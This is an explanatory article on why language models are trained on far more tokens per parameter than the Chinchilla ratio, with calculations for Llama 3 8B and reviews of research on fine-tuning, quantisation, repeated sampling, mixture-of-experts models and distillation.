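In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman reported the same rise across open-weight models on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. Tokens per active parameter (the parameters a model uses for each token) had grown by a factor of 3.1 each year since 2022. Recent models had about 400 tokens per parameter, 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Extrapolating back at the same rate gives roughly 13 in mid-2022, so the early part of the increase only brought models up to the 20 or so that Chinchilla recommended. BLOOM, a 176B model from that year, had about two.

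By November 2026 the typical small model was far past that level. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) checked 257 base models whose developers had published both parameter and training token counts. Among dense models, the median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter for those under 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 for those between 10 and 100 billion. Smaller models had higher ratios, as in the first LLaMA family. Developers who publish neither count may train at different ratios.

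The shift has also changed how researchers test new designs. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026), which cites Llama 3 8B's 15 trillion training tokens as an example of current practice, describes a 136M model that reuses some of its layers. It predicted text better than a standard 238M model at about 50 training tokens per parameter of the standard model, but very slightly worse at about 400. An advantage measured near the Chinchilla ratio may therefore disappear at the ratios developers now use.

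### Llama 3 8B on de Vries's curve

Llama 3 8B was trained at such a ratio, and most of its predicted loss above the irreducible error comes from its size. With the coefficients de Vries used, the size term is 0.191 for its 8 billion parameters and the data term is 0.077 for its 15 trillion tokens, a total of 0.268. A compute-optimal model with the same total would have a size term of 0.122 and a data term of 0.145. It would need about 30 billion parameters, 3.8 times as many as Llama 3 8B.

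| | Post's coefficients | Corrected coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal model with the same loss | 30B | 34B |
| Its training tokens | 1.56T | 0.64T |
| Llama 3 8B's size fraction (k_N) | 27% | 24% |
| Token multiple (k_D) | 9.6 | 23 |
| Compute overhead | about 155% | about 450% |

All the figures in the table are calculated. Changing the coefficients barely alters the size fraction but nearly triples the overhead, because on this part of the curve a slightly smaller fraction requires far more training text. Both columns also extrapolate the formula well beyond the training runs used to fit it.

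Educating Silicon gave a more extreme estimate for the same model, Llama 3 8B, putting it at about 20% of optimal size with 10 to 15 times the compute. The blog divided the model's tokens per parameter by Chinchilla's, got 75, and looked that number up in its column of token multiples. But the token multiple compares the model's total training tokens with those of a larger optimal model, and is only 23. The same error affects the blog's estimate that Llama 3 70B is comparable to an optimal model of about 260 billion parameters. The corrected formula gives about 185 billion.

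### Why developers accept the overhead

Heavy use can offset Llama 3 8B's training overhead of 155% or 450%, because each token the model processes takes about a quarter of the compute that the equally good optimal model would need. The savings would equal the extra training compute after about 10 trillion tokens of use with the post's coefficients, or about 11 trillion with the corrected ones. At OpenAI's reported rate of 100 billion tokens a day, that would take three to four months.

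An 8B model would use the least total compute of any size only if expected use reached about 90 trillion tokens with the post's coefficients, or 190 trillion with the corrected ones. Both figures are higher than the use at which it breaks even with the optimal model. A developer expecting 20 trillion would have done better with a model of between 8 and 30 billion parameters.

Rising demand made such volumes plausible. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) argued that until GPT-4's release in March 2023, developers had tried to reach a given level of ability with the least training compute. He argued that the surge in use afterwards made it better to train smaller models for longer. From prices and response speeds, he estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, compared with GPT-4's 1.8 trillion, though the estimate could be off by a factor of two.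 Overtraining was only one of the causes he gave for the decrease in size, along with distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one) and the adoption of the Chinchilla scaling laws.

Reasoning models strengthen the case for small models, because cheap and fast generation is more valuable when a model writes, say, ten tokens of reasoning for every token the user sees. Erdil also saw a limit to this advantage. A small model may lose track of long texts or miss complex patterns, and it then gains less from extra compute at inference. He expected most of the next generation of leading models to be larger than GPT-4.

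For very small models, the absolute cost matters more than the percentage overhead. Ben Allal and colleagues estimate that training SmolLM2 took about $250,000 of processor time. On de Vries's curve, the model is 19% of the compute-optimal size and took nearly six times the optimal compute, so an equally good compute-optimal model would have cost around $42,000 to train. But that model would have had almost 9 billion parameters, too many for most of the phones and other small devices that SmolLM2 was meant for. LFM2.5-350M was trained on 80,000 tokens per parameter, but this took only about 5.9 × 10^22 FLOP, less than StarCoderBase took in 2023.

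When the device determines the model's size, the overhead relative to a larger model matters less than whether more text still improves the small model. By the Chinchilla formula, going from 10 to 28 trillion tokens lowers the loss of a 350M model by only 0.01 to 0.02. Liquid AI presented the longer-trained version as an improvement, but it had also added large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. The announcement therefore doesn't show how much the extra text contributed.

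Results from Meta suggest that the choice of training text can matter more than the amount. Zhao and colleagues report in *MobileLLM-R1* (2026) that their 950M model matched or beat Qwen3-0.6B on several reasoning benchmarks after training on about 4.2 trillion tokens, 11.7% as many. The comparison is uneven because their model has over 50% more parameters. Still, training on 4,400 tokens per parameter can evidently produce reasoning scores similar to those from a nominal 60,000.

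### Mixture-of-experts models

A small dense model takes little compute to run and fits on modest hardware. A mixture-of-experts model can have the first advantage without the second. It divides much of its network into many parts, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The active parameters determine the compute per token, but the hardware still has to store all the parameters.

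| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 37B | 14.8T | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000B | 32B | 15.5T | 16 | 484 |
| Trinity Nano | 6B | 1B | 10T | 1,700 | 10,000 |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 8B | 1B | 38T | 4,800 | 38,000 |

The figures for the two large models come from Epoch AI, those for Trinity Nano from the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), and those for the last model from AI Productivity's *Liquid AI Releases 8B MoE Model Trained on 38 Trillion Tokens*. Trinity Nano needs about as much compute per token as a dense 1B model but as much memory as a 6B one, so whether it counts as small depends on whether the user is limited by compute or, as on a phone, by memory.

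De Vries's equation has only one N, and for a mixture-of-experts model neither the active nor the total parameter count fits it well. Training and inference compute depend on the active parameters. But the experts that a given token skips have also learned from the training text, so treating the model as a dense one of its active size understates its capacity and exaggerates the overtraining. Counting all the parameters does the opposite, because no token uses all of them. DeepSeek-V3 is almost exactly at Chinchilla's ratio by its total parameters and 20 times beyond it by its active ones.

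Somala and Edelman's trend and Huang and colleagues' median for mixture-of-experts models (1,640 tokens per parameter) both count only active parameters, so part of the measured growth may come from the shift from dense to mixture-of-experts models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, on 15.6 trillion tokens, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3. V3 has more parameters in total, but it was trained on ten times as many tokens per active parameter.

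## 2024 to 2026: the costs of overtraining and other routes to a small model

De Vries's curve rests on the assumption that any two models with the same loss are equally good, which he listed among the post's weaknesses. But few people use a language model straight after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers usually fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions or handles a particular task. Many also store its parameters at lower precision to save memory. In 2024 and 2025, researchers found that long pretraining can make a model's performance suffer more from both steps.

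### Fine-tuning after long pretraining

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints (copies saved during training) of three open models. The clearest result came from OLMo-1B, a model of about a billion parameters pretrained on 3 trillion tokens. Before fine-tuning, its performance rose steadily with more pretraining. After fine-tuning on assistant conversations, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% lower on school science questions. Overall, it dropped to the level of the checkpoint at 1.5 trillion tokens, halfway through pretraining.

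The decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. The team found no such decline in 7B models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter. If the decline depends on this ratio, a 7B model would need 17.5 trillion tokens for an equivalent test, so the larger models may not have reached the turning point.

To find the cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the trained parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained, an effect they call progressive sensitivity. Early in training, the model improves faster than its sensitivity grows. Later, the growing sensitivity outweighs the improvement, and the error after adding noise starts to rise. This rise starts earlier in training when more noise is added. Fine-tuning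 also changes the parameters, and it produced the same pattern when the team kept the learning rate (which sets how large each change is) constant.

A simplified network of two linear layers shows how this can happen. It learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the squared error by σ², but noise in the parameters then distorts that feature, adding an error of at least 2dγ²σ, where d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. Once the remaining features are weaker than 2dγ², learning another one adds more error than it removes.

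Smaller changes during fine-tuning can prevent the damage, but the model may then learn less of the new task. Even when the team chose the best learning rate for each checkpoint of a 30M-parameter model, long pretraining eventually worsened general text prediction for four of the six fine-tuning tasks and performance on the task itself for two.

A reply to Timbers's post, in *Large language models aren't trained enough*, had argued that a larger model learns more from each new example, so a system that has to keep learning from little data may need to be larger than even the Chinchilla optimum.

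These experiments show that a model with a lower pretraining loss can be worse after fine-tuning. They don't directly test de Vries's assumption that models with equal loss have equal ability, because they compare a model with an earlier version of itself. A developer choosing a model size would want to compare an overtrained small model with a larger compute-optimal one of the same pretraining loss, after fine-tuning both.

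In Springer and colleagues' tests, the base models always improved with more text. Banaxi's hobby-scale experiment, *Extreme Overtraining in Tiny Language Models*, found an exception at much higher ratios of tokens to parameters. Banaxi trained a model of 0.9 million parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Its combined benchmark score peaked at 4.55 after 20 billion tokens, about 22,000 per parameter, then fell 27% to 3.31 by 180 billion. The same design did no better than chance at the Chinchilla ratio.

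Liquid AI's 350M model was trained on 80,000 tokens per parameter, far beyond that peak, but it is also almost 400 times larger. Banaxi's vocabulary had only 384 entries, so each token covered much less text than usual and the ratios are not directly comparable. The Banaxi run also used less than a thousandth of SantaCoder's training compute. The result is a reason to test benchmark scores during very long runs, but it cannot establish a limit for models that people use.

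### Storing parameters at lower precision

Developers usually train models with 16 bits per parameter. Quantisation rounds the parameters to fewer bits, often four, which take a quarter of the memory. Rounding slightly disturbs the parameters, so progressive sensitivity suggests that it would damage overtrained models more.

That is what Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, had already found. (Two of them later co-wrote the fine-tuning paper.) They trained models of 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, reaching almost 900 tokens per parameter, and then quantised them. The extra loss fitted this formula:

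extra loss = C × (D^g / N^h) × e^(−P/c)

P is the number of bits per parameter after rounding, and C, g, h and c are fitted constants. Since g and h are similar, the extra loss depends roughly on D/N, the number of tokens per parameter, and it grows exponentially as the number of bits falls. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training on more text packs more information into a model's parameters, so rounding them destroys more.

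The formula implies that extra text can eventually make the quantised model worse. Training 1% longer lowers the data term B/D^β by about β percent of itself and raises the quantisation penalty by about g percent of itself. The two effects cancel when

g × extra loss from quantisation = β × B/D^β

Beyond that point, training on more text makes the quantised model worse, even though the original still improves. The experiments showed this decline at the highest ratios.

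Later evidence from much larger models points to another cause. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, quantised hundreds of checkpoints from six open training projects, with models of up to 32 billion parameters and runs of up to 15 trillion tokens. For SmolLM3, quantisation error rose early, then stayed roughly constant for about 10 trillion tokens, or 3,300 per parameter. It jumped only when the developers began to lower the learning rate, as is normal at the end of a run.

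The team then trained a 160M model and lowered its learning rate at different points between 12 and 100 billion tokens. The final quantisation errors were similar despite the eightfold difference in training text. The team also repeated part of Kumar and colleagues' experiment. With the original schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually throughout training, quantisation harmed models more the longer they trained. When the team instead kept the rate constant and lowered it late in training, the harm stayed stable for the 160M model and grew more slowly for a 70M one.

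So the number of tokens per parameter does not determine the damage by itself, though the 70M result suggests that it has some effect. Developers cannot just leave out the final drop in learning rate, because the unquantised model's loss falls sharply during it. They can instead keep the rate higher earlier in training, or average several versions of the model. SmolLM3's released version, a blend of two checkpoints, lost less from 3-bit quantisation than either checkpoint did. Springer and colleagues' small models were also trained with a gradually falling learning rate, so that schedule, rather than the number of tokens, may explain part of their evidence.

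Another way to limit the damage is to round the parameters during training, so that the model adapts to the lower precision. In Kumar and colleagues' formula for this method, fewer bits act like fewer parameters:

effective N = N × (1 − e^(−P/c_w))

where c_w is another fitted constant. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses the same approach, with a different curve for the effect of precision. In both laws the data term stays as it was, so more text always helps. A low-precision model simply sits further down de Vries's curve than its parameter count suggests. *1-Bit Wonder* fitted its law to models of 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters trained on 8 to 50 billion tokens, at most about 60 per parameter, and it therefore offers little evidence about heavy overtraining.

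### Small models with many attempts

Repeated sampling gives small models an advantage that de Vries did not count. If a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A small model is less likely to be right each time, but a developer can afford more attempts. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* chooses the model size, the training tokens and the number of attempts together, within two budgets:

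6 × N × D ≤ training budget

2 × N × k ≤ inference budget

The inference budget covers the compute for one token in each of the k answers, so halving the model's size doubles the number of answers for the same budget. Sardana and colleagues had added training and inference compute together, and a smaller model lowered the total. Here the developer uses the saved compute to generate more answers.

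One version of the law adds a term for repeated sampling to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

With a fixed inference budget, k is the budget divided by 2N, so the last term becomes G × (2N/budget)^γ, which grows with model size. Because a larger model gets fewer attempts, the best model is smaller and trained for longer than the Chinchilla formula alone implies.

The team fitted its laws to 106 checkpoints with 5 million to 901 million parameters, including 21 newly trained to reach higher ratios of tokens to parameters. The eight tasks included completing passages, answering science questions and simple arithmetic. For the largest training budget, the best overtrained checkpoint beat the best Chinchilla-style one on all eight tasks, and on six of them the winner had 37 million parameters. By the 6 × N × D rule, this 37M model had trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter.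 The inference budget allowed it 27 attempts, compared with two for a 455M model. On LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage, the 37M model succeeded on 49.9% of questions and the 455M model on 27.3%.

The overtrained models still did better after fine-tuning, with both methods, on the three tasks that had training sets. On SciQ, a set of science questions, they scored 56.1% against 29.0% with one method and 66.8% against 57.6% with the other. The recommended amount of overtraining was somewhat lower than for the base models, as Springer and colleagues' findings would suggest. This comparison is closer to the one a developer needs because it sets small overtrained models against larger ones after fine-tuning, although it matches them on compute instead of loss.

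The experiments are tiny, however, and many of the scores are too low to be useful. On OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, the overtrained base model won with 1.4% against 0.3%. The paper's forecasts run up to 10^25 FLOP, about 400,000 times the largest training budget in the experiments. Its measure also counts a question as solved if any answer is right, so the user needs a way to recognise the right answer. A program can often do this for code or formal proofs, but checking answers to an open question may cost more than generating the extra samples.

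### Model shape and speed

De Vries assumed that a smaller model runs faster. Bian, Yan and Venkataraman found in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) that models of the same size can differ in response time by a factor of up to 3.5. A model processes its layers one after another, but a chip can do much of the work within a layer in parallel. A wide model with few layers therefore answers faster than a narrow one with many. In their tests, MiniCPM-1B was slower than Qwen2.5-14B, which has roughly 14 times as many parameters.

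Bian and colleagues added the shape to the Chinchilla formula, using R for the width divided by the number of layers:

L = (E + A/N^α + B/D^β) × (1 + εR^γ)

If two models have the same R, the last factor is the same for both and cancels when their losses are set equal, so De Vries's derivation still holds. If the smaller model has a different shape, the curve no longer gives the right number of tokens.

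They trained 63 models to fit and test the law, and used it to choose the shape of Morph-1B, which answered 1.8 times faster than comparable open models at similar accuracy. Their method starts from limits on size, training text and response time, so unlike Sardana and colleagues' method, it doesn't require a forecast of lifetime use. They tested speed with one request at a time on a single processor, so a service that handles many requests together may gain less from a change of shape.

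### Training a large model and shrinking it

The commenter had preferred compressing a large model to overtraining a small one, but Timbers had replied that compression should work on models of any size, so developers should both overtrain and compress. Kumar and colleagues' results weaken this argument because an overtrained model may lose more from quantisation, though Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' results partly restore it.

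In the case of Llama 3 8B, training a larger model and quantising it looks better than overtraining a small one. With de Vries's coefficients, an equally good compute-optimal model would have about 30 billion parameters and take about 40% as much compute to train. At 4 bits per parameter it would need 15 gigabytes, slightly less than the 16 gigabytes of Llama 3 8B at 16 bits. The two would run at similar speeds for a single user, because the hardware would spend most of its time reading parameters from memory.

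The advantage shrinks if Llama 3 8B is also quantised to 4 bits, because it then needs only 4 gigabytes. Quantising only the stored parameters does not reduce the number of operations, so the 30B model still performs almost four times as many per token. This matters to a company that serves many users at once.

Pruning and distillation reduce the number of parameters. Pruning can remove whole layers or parts of them, and the developer then retrains the remaining model to recover the lost quality. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), Muralidharan and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia made 8B and 4B models from a 15B one, using up to 40 times fewer training tokens for each than training from scratch would need. The compute saving for the whole family was only a factor of 1.8, because Nvidia still had to train the 15B model, which it did on 8 trillion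 tokens, or over 500 per parameter.

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". Ordinary training text shows only which token came next, but the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, so the student gets more information from each position. The forum post *Thoughts on knowledge distillation* describes either running the teacher alongside the student during training or storing the teacher's outputs beforehand, which takes a great deal of space. The teacher and student may also split text into different tokens, which makes their probabilities hard to compare.

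Running the teacher is expensive in itself. By the usual counts (2 × N operations per token to run a model, 6 × N to train one), the total relative to training the student alone on the same text is

1 + N_teacher / (3 × N_student)

An 8B student with a 70B teacher therefore needs almost four times the compute per token, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. If nobody else uses the teacher's outputs, distillation saves compute only if it cuts the number of training tokens by more than that factor.

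In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge and colleagues at Apple found that if a teacher already exists, or many students will share it, distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, which grows with the student's size. If a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training is generally better. The objection to overtraining is therefore strongest for large companies that already have a big model, and weakest for the developers with few processors whom de Vries had in mind, unless they can use someone else's model as a teacher.

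Some researchers see large models mainly as a step towards small ones. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that models are so large because training makes them memorise the internet. He said they must grow before they can shrink, because the training text mixes examples of reasoning with facts. In July 2026 Colin Raffel suggested in *When will language models be good enough?* that developers might do better to shrink models that are already good enough than to keep scaling up.

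Large companies combine these methods with long training. Meta made the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2 in 2024 by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, then used the outputs of larger models to help train them on up to 9 trillion tokens. Google used distillation for all sizes of Gemma 3 in 2025, and still trained the 1B model at about 100 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters.
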